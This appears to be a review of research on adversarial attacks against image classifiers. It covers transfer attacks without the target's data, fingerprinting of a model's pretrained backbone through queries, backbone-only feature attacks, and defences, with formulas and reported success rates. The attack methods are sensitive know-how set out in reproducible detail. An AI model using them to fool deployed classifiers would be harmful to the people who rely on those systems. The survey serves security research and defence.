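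The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared images, because the surrogates with shared data also had 40 times as many classes and far more training images. The test was also easier for the attacker than the word "pure" suggests. The generator was trained and tested on only six categories, all in ImageNet. ImageNet's photographs also came from the web, and Jalwana and colleagues don't report checking for duplicates. They don't state a perturbation budget either, which makes these figures hard to compare with other studies.

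Jalwana and colleagues also swapped the roles, using public ImageNet networks as surrogates and networks trained on the downloaded images as targets. This is closer to a real attack on a private model. Accuracy fell by 31 points on average for two-class targets, 38 for 14-class targets and 50 for 25-class targets. They conclude that two-class models are inherently more robust, but these models also have less accuracy to lose, since guessing gets half the answers right when the classes are equally common.

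### Targeted attacks without shared labels

A targeted attack seems impossible if the surrogate has no score for the label the attacker wants. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, got round this by aiming for a similar category that the surrogate does have, called a *proxy*:

1. The attacker sends ordinary images from each of the surrogate's categories to the target and records the answers. A target that knows snakes but not lizards will label many lizards "snake".
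2. For the label they want, the attacker picks a surrogate category that the target often gives that label.
3. They change the image to look like the proxy to the surrogate, then send it to the target.

Inkawhich and colleagues tried two attacks for the last step. One uses momentum to raise the surrogate's final score for the proxy. The other, the *feature distribution attack*, works on a set of layers $\mathcal{L}$ inside the surrogate and looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that maximises

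$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\left[\,p\big(y_{\text{proxy}}\mid f_\ell(x+\delta)\big)+\eta\,\frac{\lVert f_\ell(x+\delta)-f_\ell(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_\ell(x)\rVert_2}\right]$$

Here $f_\ell(x)$ denotes the features at layer $\ell$, and $p$ is the probability that an extra classifier, which the attacker trains on those features, assigns to the proxy. The second term rewards moving the features away from the original ones, and $\eta$ sets its weight.

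To test this, they grouped 150 ImageNet categories into 30 broad ones and gave 15 to the surrogates and 15 to the targets, with no shared images. In the easier split, both sides had related categories, such as spaniels and terriers. In the harder split, the two sides had less in common, with all the dogs on one and all the cats on the other. They also used ImageNet networks as surrogates to attack networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories. Only eight of the 20 labels they aimed for in those attacks also exist in ImageNet.

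The attacks had a perturbation budget of 16/255, and the success rates cover only images that the target classified correctly before the attack. The table shows the average success rate over the pairs of label and proxy in each test.

| Test | Pairs | Chosen label, output attack | Chosen label, feature attack | Any wrong label, feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related categories | 11 | 7% | 33% | 63% |
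| Less related categories | 10 | 5% | 21% | 54% |
| Places365, label also in ImageNet | 8 | 3% | 44% | 89% |
| Places365, label not in ImageNet | 12 | 2% | 26% | 84% |

On Places365, targeted attacks succeeded much more often for labels that both models had, but the rate of errors of any kind was nearly the same for shared and unshared labels. The choice of attack made a bigger difference than whether the labels were shared.

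Success rates varied widely around these averages. Using spaniels as the proxy produced a dog label 69% of the time. Using boats as the proxy for large vehicles worked only 2% of the time, even though the target often classified ordinary boat images as large vehicles. Success also depended on the starting image. The attack changed the label to snake for 84% of monkey images but only 32% of clothing images. Inkawhich and colleagues chose labels with strong proxies, so a label picked at random would probably be harder to reach.

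The matching step can take many queries. For Places365, the researchers ran the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set through one of the target networks. But the matches hardly depended on the target's architecture, and many were easy to guess, so an attacker might need far fewer queries or none.

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) point out in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* that five earlier targeted attacks that seemed to work across datasets used a surrogate trained on the supposedly unknown dataset. Their own attack trains only on ImageNet and uses a picture of the target class as a guide. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, it produced the chosen label 5% to 21% of the time on models that identify birds, cars or aircraft, compared with less than 2% for two older attacks under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, the new attack succeeded 9%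 to 13% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

### Untargeted attacks from ImageNet alone

An untargeted attack doesn't need a matching label. It only has to spoil the features that the target uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, trained a generator on the full ImageNet training set, using a public ImageNet network as the surrogate. The generator takes an image $x$ and produces an altered version $x'$. Training adjusts the generator's weights $\theta$ to make the two versions' features at a middle layer $L$ of the surrogate as different as possible:

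$$\min_{\theta}\ \cos\big(f^{L}(x'),\, f^{L}(x)\big)$$

The formula uses no labels, so the trained generator can alter images from any dataset. It never queries the target. The table shows the targets' accuracy (%) with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

| Target's task | Clean images | PGD | *Beyond ImageNet Attack* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, cars and aircraft (average) | 90.9 | 84.1 | 29.2 |
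| CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 84.6 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3 | 54.3 | 39.0 |
| STL-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) | 77.6 | 74.6 | 69.8 |
| SVHN (digits from house numbers) | 96.0 | 93.8 | 86.1 |

ImageNet attacks made with PGD hardly affect bird, car and aircraft models, but those models classified fewer than a third of the images correctly when attacked with the generator. A variant that gives more weight to the most active parts of the feature maps lowered their accuracy to 20.8%.

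These targets may have been more similar to the surrogate than one would expect from their labels. *Learning Semantically Enhanced Feature for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2020) fine-tunes every layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on the same bird, car and aircraft datasets. If Zhang, Li and colleagues' targets also started from such pretrained weights, their features came partly from ImageNet. Image size could also explain the difference between the tasks, since the bird, car and aircraft images are 448 pixels wide and those in CIFAR and SVHN are 32.

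The attacker also has to choose which layer to attack. *NAT* (2025) points out that *Beyond ImageNet Attack* needs additional models to find the best layer, although an attacker could use public networks for this.

The images used to build an attack may matter less than the surrogate. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tested universal perturbations against CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and their captions. Perturbations built with ImageNet images succeeded 69.2% of the time on average across eight classification datasets, compared with 65.4% for those built with MSCOCO images.

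### Attacks from a few images

In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave the attacker no pretrained network and very little data. They trained a cut-down ResNet-18 on 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, about one per category, and it labelled only 2.4% of test images correctly. But a network's early layers detect simple patterns, which can be learned from few images, so Sun and colleagues attacked only those layers.

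Their attack changes an image until its early features resemble those of a guide image $x_g$ from another category. It also allows for differences between the surrogate's first layer and the target's. If the surrogate's first-layer weights are $w$ and the target's are $w + wA$, for some unknown $A$, then

$$(w + wA)\,x = w\,(x + Ax)$$

An error in the weights therefore has the same effect as a change to the input. Sun and colleagues look for an adversarial example that still works under the worst small changes, $\Delta_g$ and $\Delta_s$, to the guide image and the altered image:

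$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{\lVert\Delta_g\rVert,\,\lVert\Delta_s\rVert\le\tau} d\big(\varphi(x_g+\Delta_g),\,\varphi(x'+\Delta_s)\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ gives the early features, $d$ measures the distance between them, and $\tau$ limits the changes. The table shows the average accuracy of seven ImageNet networks under PGD versions of each attack. Their average accuracy without an attack was 67.0%.

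| Surrogate's training images | Part attacked | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Output | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| 1,000 | Early layers | 26.7% | 47.6% |
| 1,000 | Early layers, allowing for errors | 17.4% | 42.6% |
| 1.2 million | Output | 14.3% | 23.7% |

In Sun and colleagues' main result, an attacker with 1,000 images instead of the full training set loses only about 3 percentage points, leaving accuracy at 17.4% rather than 14.3%. But this result uses a budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, which allows changes of about 25 levels out of 255, well above the common limit of 16. At 0.05, or about 13 levels, they found a gap of 19 points. The 14.3% also comes from PGD, which wasn't the strongest attack with full data. Adding input diversity lowered accuracy to 9.7% at the larger budget, which widens the 3-point gap to almost 8.

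With the larger budget, the attack lowered accuracy to 39.4% even when the surrogate was trained on only two images. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell to 14.2%, about the same as PGD achieved with the full training set.

The attacker still had images from the target's collection. Sun and colleagues tested an attacker without them by using a surrogate trained on STL-10. The attack reduced the target's accuracy to 16.0%, but this result is weaker evidence than it looks because STL-10's labelled images came from ImageNet.

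### What each attacker still had

| Attack | Surrogate's images | Labels | Public ImageNet network as surrogate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalwana and colleagues, main test | Downloaded from the web | Tested categories all shared | No | None |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, on Places365 | ImageNet | Some shared | Yes | Unaltered images only |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | ImageNet | Not needed | Yes | None |
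| Sun and colleagues, main test | 1,000 from the target's collection | Shared | No | None |

These assumptions account for part of the disagreement. Zhang, Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who lacked the target's data but had all of ImageNet and a strong public surrogate. Sun and colleagues' attacker had no public surrogate but did have the target's labels and the same kind of images. Their attack came close to the full-data one only with a large budget. Other attacks work without the target's data but require access to the target. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026), the attacker uses photographs of faces to attack bird classifiers, but also has access to the classifier under attack.

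The rest of the disagreement comes mostly from differences in the attacks and their goals. Targeted attacks and attacks on the surrogate's output became much less effective when the data or labels differed, while untargeted attacks on features often still worked. Jalwana and colleagues are right that shared data inflates success rates, but in their tests the attacks still did most of their damage without it.

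None of these studies combined a small budget, no queries and a target with no link to ImageNet. The closest is probably Zhang, Li and colleagues' test on house numbers, which look little like ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell by only 10 points in that test, but such tiny images are a poor guide to larger specialised ones, such as medical scans.

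## Finding out which public network a model was built on

An attacker who lacks the target's data may still be able to work out which public network the target was built on. The attacker can use public information to list likely networks, but usually has to send images to the target to find out which one is right.

### Why the list of candidates is short

Many developers reuse public models. *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort scientific papers and found 4,656 natural-science papers that used deep learning. Of these, 1,833 (39%) reused a pretrained model, most often by adapting it to a new task. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) draws on a dataset of 28,575 GitHub projects that take models from two public collections, Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub.

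A small fraction of the available models gets most of the downloads. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, and the 1,000 most popular accounted for 78% of all downloads by October 2025 (*Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, 2025). When Longpre, Akiki and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, 2,875 models accounted for half of the total (*Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025). In a July 2026 snapshot of the 3,000 most downloaded models, the top 100 accounted for 53% of that group's downloads (Friedman, *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*).

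These counts cover every kind of model, and text models lead. Vision models make up 21% of downloads from the 50 most popular publishers, with CLIP in first place. In Longpre and colleagues' ranking, one version of CLIP has 2.1% of all downloads and timm, a collection of pretrained image networks, has 2.3%. None of these figures measures how concentrated the use of ImageNet backbones is. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really needs. To reduce this problem, the ranking counts only downloads within a year of a model's release.

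The most popular public networks also change over time. *Vision Language Models* (2025), a survey of 26,000 papers, found that abstracts mentioned ResNet-type networks and ViT about half as often by 2025 as before. This doesn't prove that the older networks are disappearing, because researchers can use a network without naming it in the abstract. But newer systems that combine images and text often use a frozen CLIP as their image backbone, so an attacker would need to add newer networks to the list of candidates.

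Default settings narrow the list further. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) examined the official tutorials for three popular tools. Google's used Inception-v3 with a frozen backbone, and users had to edit the code to use anything else. Microsoft's used ResNet-18 with full fine-tuning. PyTorch's was Chilamkurthy's ants-and-bees example, which still used ResNet-18 when PyTorch last updated it in January 2025. At the time of the study, PyTorch offered only six kinds of pretrained image classifier. Google also advertised the names of some customers who had used its service, which gave attackers possible targets.

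### A test that uses the target's scores

Wang, Yao and colleagues also devised a way to check the candidates, known as *fingerprinting*. It assumes that the developer froze the backbone and added a single-layer head. For an image $x$, the target's raw scores are then

$$S(x) = W\,T(x) + b$$

where $T(x)$ is the backbone's features, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the head. The attacker doesn't know $W$ or $b$, but has the public weights of each candidate backbone. For each candidate, they make an image whose features are all close to zero. If that candidate is the right one, $W\,T(x)$ almost vanishes and the scores are just $b$. The entries of $b$ turned out to be nearly equal in practice, so the target gives every class about the same probability. If the candidate is wrong, the image has ordinary features in the target's real backbone, and the probabilities stay uneven.

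The researchers measured unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the values are equal and 0.72 for four classes with 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. They built seven targets, each from a different public network, and sent each target ten images per candidate. The coefficient averaged less than 0.06 for the right candidate and more than 0.44 for every wrong one.

The test could also distinguish two releases of Inception-v3 that had the same architecture but different weights. This helps an attacker because popular architectures such as ResNet-50 come with more than one set of public weights.

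But the test needs the target's scores, and many services return only a label. It also fails if the developer retrained part of the backbone. On a traffic-sign model with 10 of its 16 layers frozen and a flower model with none frozen, the coefficient was always above 0.83. So if the coefficient is high for every candidate, either the right network isn't on the list or the developer changed that network. Either way, the attacker may prefer an easier target.

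### A test that needs only labels

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, removed the need for scores. (The "teacher" is the public network, and the "student" is the model built on it.) Their test uses pairs of images:

1. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph $x$ and a candidate backbone $F$.
2. Starting from a plain grey image, they search for a second image $z$ that has nearly the same features as $x$:

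$$z = \arg\min_{\tilde z \in [0,255]} \lVert F(\tilde z) - F(x) \rVert_2$$

3. They check that the original public network gives $x$ and $z$ the same label, and start again if it doesn't.
4. They send both images to the target. If the target gives them the same label, the pair counts as a match.

The attacker repeats this with many photographs for each candidate and picks the candidate with the most matches. The search in step 2 takes 30,000 small adjustments, but it runs on the attacker's own computer, and the attacker can reuse the finished pairs on other targets.

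$z$ often looks like noise, because nothing in the search makes it look like $x$. If the target uses $F$, its head receives nearly the same features for both images and will probably give them the same label, whatever its task is. A different backbone usually extracts different features from the two images. The test can also work on a fine-tuned model if its features are still close to the public network's.

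Chen and colleagues used a pool of seven ImageNet networks: DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2, ResNet-18, VGG-16, VGG-19 and two versions of AlexNet from different providers. They built three classifiers on each network for each of six tasks, including handwritten digits, faces, and cats and dogs. All 126 classifiers had frozen backbones. The attacker knew which layers the developer had kept and how the target prepared its images, but had no data from the target's task and used photographs from an unrelated public collection instead.

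| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | Backbone identified, using photographs | Backbone identified, using random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| 5 | 70 | 84.1% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 140 | 95.2% | 50.8% |
| 20 | 280 | 97.6% | 57.1% |
| 50 | 700 | 100% | 62.7% |
| 100 | 1,400 | 100% | 65.1% |

A random guess would be right 14% of the time. In the last column, the attacker had no photographs and used random pixels for $x$. Targets often gave all these images the same label, which made the candidates hard to tell apart.

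The test works better on targets with more classes, because two unrelated images are then less likely to get the same label by chance. On three cat-and-dog classifiers built on VGG-16, 66% to 86% of the pairs made for VGG-19 matched, even though VGG-19 was the wrong candidate. On classifiers with 100 classes, only 4% to 13% matched.

Accidental matches can also mislead the attacker when there are ten classes. One digit classifier built on VGG-19 matched 86% of the pairs made for AlexNet, possibly because it gave most meaningless images the same digit. Chen and colleagues therefore added a stricter check, which ignores all matches on the most common label and requires at least seven other matches. Suppose 16 pairs match, nine of them on "3", four on "7" and three on "8". Dropping the nine leaves seven, just enough to pass. If the target labelled these images at random, no label except the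 most common one could have a probability above 1/2, so seven such matches would have a probability of at most $(1/2)^7$, or 1 in 128.

Every identification that passed this check was correct, even with random noise. But few passed when the attacker sent few queries. Only 32 of the 126 passed with ten pairs per candidate, compared with 125 when the attacker used 50 pairs.

### When the right network isn't on the list

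A test that always picks the best match will name a network even when none of the candidates is right. Chen and colleagues therefore gave no answer if the best candidate matched fewer than 75% of pairs for two-class targets, or fewer than 30% for targets with ten or more classes.

They tried this on 18 classifiers built on GoogLeNet, which they had left out of the pool. The test correctly gave no answer for 13 and named a wrong network for the other five (28%). It also correctly gave no answer for 31 of 36 models trained from scratch, but was wrong about the other five (14%). Both error rates are much higher than the 100% accuracy with a complete pool would suggest. The seven-match check only rules out a target that labels the images at random.

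It is also hard to tell a public network from a fine-tuned copy of it. In another experiment, the pool included public networks and copies that the researchers had fine-tuned to contain a hidden weakness. The test identified the right version for 19 of 27 targets built on the copies and 15 of 27 built on the originals. This difficulty matters because public collections contain many fine-tuned copies of the same popular networks.

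A longer list of candidates would cover more cases but need more queries. At 50 pairs per candidate, a list of 100 networks takes 10,000 queries. Accuracy might also fall, since more wrong candidates could match by accident. Chen and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so their results don't show how well the method works on vision transformers or CLIP.

### What fine-tuning does to the test

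To test fine-tuned targets, Chen and colleagues divided each backbone into blocks of layers and retrained the last one to five blocks. The test generally became less accurate as they retrained more blocks. The right candidate stood out much less for ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121 than for AlexNet or the VGG networks. They suspect the cause is *batch normalisation*, a type of layer that rescales features using averages from the training images. Fine-tuning on new images changes these averages, which can shift all later features.

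AlexNet and ResNet-18 have only five blocks, so retraining five amounted to full fine-tuning. But when the researchers retrained four or five blocks, they used a hundredth of the learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights) that they used for one to three. They suggest that this kept the weights closer to the public ones and may have made some networks easier to identify again. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about full fine-tuning at a high learning rate.

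Some developers discard the backbone's last layers instead of retraining them. The attacker still identified all 126 backbones when the developer had removed the last block, even without knowing how many blocks remained. When the developer had removed the last two, the attacker identified 66%. Early layers detect simple patterns, which differ less from one network to another.

### What the right backbone is worth

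Once the attacker has the right backbone, they can try to make one image look like another to it. Wang, Yao and colleagues take the image they want to alter, $x$, and a guide image $x_t$ from the class they want the target to choose. They then look for an altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert T_K(x') - T_K(x_t) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) < P$$

Here $T_K$ gives the public network's features at layer $K$, the last layer the developer froze. The later layers receive only the output of layer $K$, so if the features of $x'$ exactly matched those of $x_t$, the target model would give both images the same label, however the developer had trained those later layers. A small limit on the perturbation rules out an exact match in practice, so the attack makes the features as similar as it can. The untargeted version tries five guide images and keeps the result with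 the closest match.

The budget $P$ limits DSSIM, a measure of visible distortion that ranges from 0 for identical images to a maximum of 1. It doesn't convert directly into a limit per pixel. The researchers chose budgets between 0.003 and 0.01 for the four tasks by checking that they couldn't see the changes. The table gives success rates on 1,000 attempts per task, all starting from images the target had classified correctly.

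| Target's task | Public network | Frozen layers | Chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face (trained on faces) | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | VGG-16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | VGG-16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The attack worked better when the developer had frozen more layers. But the tasks, networks and budgets also differed, so freezing may not explain the whole gap. The iris model was also unusually sensitive to noise. Untargeted attacks on it succeeded nearly every time, even when they aimed at the wrong layer.

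In another test, full fine-tuning gave almost no protection. The researchers followed PyTorch's ants-and-bees tutorial to train a frozen and a fully fine-tuned version of the classifier. With a budget of 0.001, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time on the frozen version and 87.4% on the fine-tuned one. They think the weights had hardly changed, because the tutorial trains briefly at a low learning rate. The 87.4% isn't comparable with the 1.1% for flowers. With only two classes, any wrong answer is the attacker's target, so the fairer comparison is with 37.3%. Even so, neither an attacker nor a defender can tell how much of the public network is left just from knowing that a model was fully fine-tuned.

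The attack's success also depends on which layer it targets. On the face model, attacks on layer 13 or deeper produced the chosen label at least 88% of the time, while attacks on layer 10 or shallower did so at most 1.2% of the time. For traffic signs, attacks on layer 10, the last frozen layer, worked best.

Knowing the backbone was almost useless when the attack aimed at the public network's own labels. Wang, Yao and colleagues used a strong white-box attack to make adversarial examples for each public network, then sent them to the model built on it. Fewer than 0.3% caused an error on any of the four tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model's new head, which has different decision boundaries. The attack also searches for the smallest change that works, and such changes rarely transfer even between networks with the same labels.

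Knowing the backbone also makes the target easier to copy. Chen and colleagues sent images to four classifiers and trained copies on the labels the classifiers returned. With 10,000 or more queries, the copies built on the right backbone agreed with the target most often. An attacker could use such a copy as a surrogate.

### Defences

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested two defences. One makes three copies of each incoming image, deletes random pixels from each copy, classifies them and takes a majority vote. The other retrains the whole model with an added penalty that pushes its features away from those of the public network. The table shows the results for the face model.

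| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Deleting about 40% of pixels | 91.4% | 30.3% | 92.5% |
| Retraining away from the public network | 95.7% | 30.9% | 91.5% |

Both defences, deleting pixels and retraining the model, stopped most of the targeted attacks but few of the untargeted ones. Deleting only 2% of the pixels cut the iris model's accuracy from 88% to 52%. An attacker can also get round this defence by deleting random pixels while making the adversarial example. Retraining raised the iris model's accuracy to 91.0% and cut the success rate of targeted attacks to 12.6%, but untargeted attacks still worked 95% of the time. Retraining the face model took about two hours, compared with minutes for ordinary training.

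Retraining also hid the backbone from the score-based test. When Chen and colleagues tried a similar method against their label-based test, the number of classifiers whose backbone they could identify fell from all 21 to 7. Cropping each image slightly before classifying it reduced the number to 13, but also lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about 5 points. Both results are still better than guessing, which would identify three on average.

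Wang, Yao and colleagues also propose building several models on different public networks and combining their predictions by vote. They didn't test this, and they note that an attacker might fool all the models at once.

### How many systems allow these tests

The models in these experiments belonged to the researchers. Wang, Yao and colleagues followed the instructions of Google, Microsoft and PyTorch but didn't attack real customers' models, for ethical reasons. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, give some idea of how often the same conditions hold in practice. They asked 271 people who work with AI in industry about one of their projects, including what outsiders could reach:

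| What outsiders could do | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| See the model's outputs | 49.1% |
| Send the model inputs | 39.5% |
| Get the model itself | 7.7% |
| Get the training data | 6.6% |

Of the participants, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models and 24.3% used no third-party models. Another question was access: 32.8% let outsiders send inputs and see outputs but gave them neither the model nor the data, which is the setting fingerprinting is meant for. If reuse and access were unrelated, about one system in six would be fine-tuned from a third-party model and allow this kind of access. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both the model and a way to send it inputs, as a white-box attack requires.

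Query limits would rule out the most reliable version of the test for many systems. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, outsiders could send no queries in 36.5% of cases and fewer than 100 in about 16%. In 24%, they could send at least 1,000, and most of those cases had no limit. Chen and colleagues' test needed 700 queries for full accuracy, but 70 were enough to identify 84% of the backbones. The score-based test also takes 70 queries with seven candidates and ten images for each. Grosse and colleagues didn't ask whether outputs included scores, so their survey doesn't show how many systems would allow the score-based test.

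The survey's percentages are only a rough guide to image classifiers. The survey covers all kinds of AI, and more than half of the participants worked with inputs of 1,000 values or fewer, far smaller than a typical photograph. Around a fifth also didn't answer the questions about access, and the participants came mainly from Europe and North America.

### What an attacker can learn without queries

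Without queries, an attacker can make good guesses but can confirm them only if the developer has published the details or the model itself.

| Unknown | Basis for a guess | Confirmation without queries | What queries can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Popular networks and tutorial defaults | Published code or documentation | Either fingerprinting test, if the network is on the list |
| Exact pretrained weights | The library's default download | Code that names the version | Both tests can separate some versions |
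| Frozen or fine-tuned | The task and the amount of training data | Published training details | A clear result from the score-based test points to a frozen backbone |
| Weights of the head | None | The published model | An approximate copy, after thousands of queries |

The amount of training data can be a strong clue to how much of the network a developer froze. With 50 photographs per person, Wang, Yao and colleagues' face model reached 97.7% accuracy when they froze everything but the head, but only 19.1% when they froze the first 13 layers and retrained the rest. A developer with so few images would have had little choice but to freeze almost everything.

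An attacker who can't see the target's outputs can still prepare images for the most likely backbone and submit them, if the system accepts inputs from outside. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 7.4% of participants had systems that accepted inputs from outsiders but showed them no outputs. An attacker targeting such a system might never find out whether their guess about the backbone was right.

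## Attacks that use only the shared backbone

Wang, Yao and colleagues' attack needs a guide image from a class that the target recognises. An attacker who only wants the target to be wrong doesn't need one and can instead push the image's features away from their original values. This takes the public backbone and the image, but no queries, labels or data from the target's task. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, built an attack of this kind and compared it with attacks that used more knowledge of the target, using 352 trained models. They conclude that an attacker with only the backbone's weights can come close to white-box results.

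### How the backbone attack works

The *backbone attack* is PGD with a different loss. Ordinary PGD raises the error of a whole classifier, including its head. The backbone attack uses only the features $B(x)$ that the public backbone computes for an image $x$. It looks for an altered image $x'$ within the perturbation budget that raises

$$L(x, x') = 1 - \cos\big(B(x), B(x')\big) = 1 - \frac{B(x)\cdot B(x')}{\lVert B(x)\rVert\,\lVert B(x')\rVert}$$

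The loss is 0 if the two sets of features point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Suppose a backbone has only two features, with values (3, 4) for the original image. If the altered image has features (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and the loss is 0.04. With (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the loss is 1. With (6, 8), the loss is still 0, because the cosine does not depend on length.

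The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker computes the original image's features once and keeps them fixed.
2. They add random noise to the image, within the budget.
3. They compute the altered image's features and the loss.
4. They take one PGD step to raise the loss, clip the result as usual and return to step 3.

Step 2 adds noise because the attack cannot start from the original image. The loss there is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and gives no direction.

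If the developer froze the backbone, the head receives exactly the features the attacker disturbed, and a large disturbance will often change the prediction. But the attack moves the features in whatever direction changes them most, which may not be toward the nearest decision boundary.

### The models and the attackers

Arakelyan and colleagues started from 21 public backbones: AlexNets, ResNets and two small vision transformers. All had been trained by *self-supervision*, meaning on images without labels. Some had learnt to colour greyscale photographs, for example, and others to put the shuffled pieces of a picture back in order. All but one were trained on ImageNet photographs.

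The researchers adapted each backbone to four tasks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of flower species and a set of cat and dog breeds. For each task they trained either the head alone or every weight, with a head of either one layer or three, which gave 16 versions of each backbone. Each version was the target in turn, with the other 15 as surrogates. A surrogate that differed from the target only in its dataset, for instance, represented an attacker who knew everything about the target's training except the data.

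Sixteen versions of each of the 21 backbones make about 5,000 pairs of surrogate and target that share a backbone. The paper reports a total of about 20,000 comparisons, so it seems to count each type of attack separately.

The white-box attacker and the attackers with surrogates used FGSM and PGD. The main results come from PGD with four times the usual number of steps. Arakelyan and colleagues took their attack settings from two earlier studies and don't state the perturbation budget. They ran the *Square attack* as a black-box comparison, which tries random changes and checks the target's response to each.

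### Which missing knowledge costs the most

For each type of missing knowledge, Arakelyan and colleagues measured how far the surrogate attacks fell short of the white-box attack. The gap was largest when the tuning mode (head only or all weights) was unknown, followed by the dataset and then the depth of the head. They show the sizes of these gaps in charts and give only the ranking in the text.

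Surrogate attacks came close to white-box success when the target's developer had trained only the head, but they worked much less well when the developer had trained every weight. In the latter case, extra knowledge of the target's training made almost no difference. The ranking therefore applies mostly to targets with frozen backbones.

A statistical test in the same paper supports this reading. It compares the targets' uncertainty after an attack, measured by how evenly they spread their probabilities over the classes. The F-statistic, which should be about 1 if a grouping makes no difference, was 1,238.7 when the researchers grouped the results by the target's tuning mode and 0.5 when they grouped them by the surrogate's. By this measure, the developer's choice of tuning mode affected the targets' uncertainty far more than the attacker's assumption about it did.

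Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, derive a formula that helps to explain why full fine-tuning weakens such attacks. A network is a chain of blocks, and the gradient that an attacker follows is a product with one factor per block. Suppose there are two blocks, with factors $F_1$ and $F_2$ in the public network, and fine-tuning changes these factors by $H_1$ and $H_2$. The target's gradient then differs from the one the attacker computes by

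$$(F_2+H_2)(F_1+H_1) - F_2F_1 = F_2H_1 + H_2F_1 + H_2H_1$$

Every block that changes adds to the error, and the changes also multiply one another. With a frozen backbone, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are zero, so the two gradients differ only because of the unknown head. The formula doesn't show how large the changes are, and they can be tiny, as they probably were in Wang, Yao and colleagues' ants-and-bees classifier.

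According to Arakelyan and colleagues, the backbone attack did better than almost all the surrogate attacks, even though most of those attackers knew more about the target. One possible reason is that PGD on a complete surrogate pushes the image across that surrogate's decision boundaries, which depend on its head and may not exist in the target. The backbone attack doesn't use a head, so it can't overfit to one. Attacks on middle layers transfer well between ImageNet networks for a similar reason. The researchers didn't test whether this explains the backbone attack's advantage.

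They also found that the backbone attack shifted the target's probabilities more, on average, than the white-box attack did, and they treat this as a sign of a more disruptive attack. But a larger shift doesn't mean more errors. Nothing makes an attack on the features stop near a decision boundary, while a white-box attack can cause a wrong answer with a smaller change in the probabilities.

### Backbone weights against training details

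Arakelyan and colleagues also claim that having the backbone's weights is as useful as knowing everything about the target except its weights. To test this, they trained two sets of models from one backbone, a ResNet-50 pretrained with the self-supervised method SwAV. The sets matched in dataset, tuning mode and head depth, and differed only in batch size, the number of images the network processes before each update of its weights. One set supplied the targets and the other the surrogates, which represented an attacker who knew all the training details but lacked the final weights. The backbone attack did as well as this attacker or better, with only small differences on the flower and pet datasets.

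But the surrogates came from the same pretrained backbone as the targets, so both attackers had its weights. Only one also had the training details. The experiment supports the conclusion that training details add little once an attacker has the right backbone. It didn't test how an attacker with the training details would do without the backbone.

In all the paper's grey-box experiments, the surrogate shared the target's exact pretrained weights, so "minimal tuning knowledge" here includes the information most valuable to an attacker. The experiments don't cover an attacker who has to guess the backbone or who has a different release of the same architecture. Fingerprinting can sometimes identify the backbone, but it requires queries and a list of candidate networks that includes the right one.

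### Checking the comparison with other attacks

The black-box comparison is weak because Arakelyan and colleagues allowed the Square attack only ten queries per image. The attack improves an image gradually through random changes, and they note that query-based attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. They call the black-box budgets "sizable" in the abstract, which doesn't fit a limit of ten. The result shows that an attacker with the backbone and no queries can beat one with ten queries and no backbone, but not that the backbone helps more than the usual number of queries would.

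The success rate also makes the attacks look closer to white-box performance than they may have been, because it includes images that the target misclassified before the attack. Suppose a target misclassifies 30% of clean images, a white-box attack raises the error to 100%, and a backbone attack raises it to 65%. The backbone attack seems almost two-thirds as effective as the white-box attack. But if it corrects none of the original errors, it fools the target on only half of the images that the target originally classified correctly (35 out of 70).

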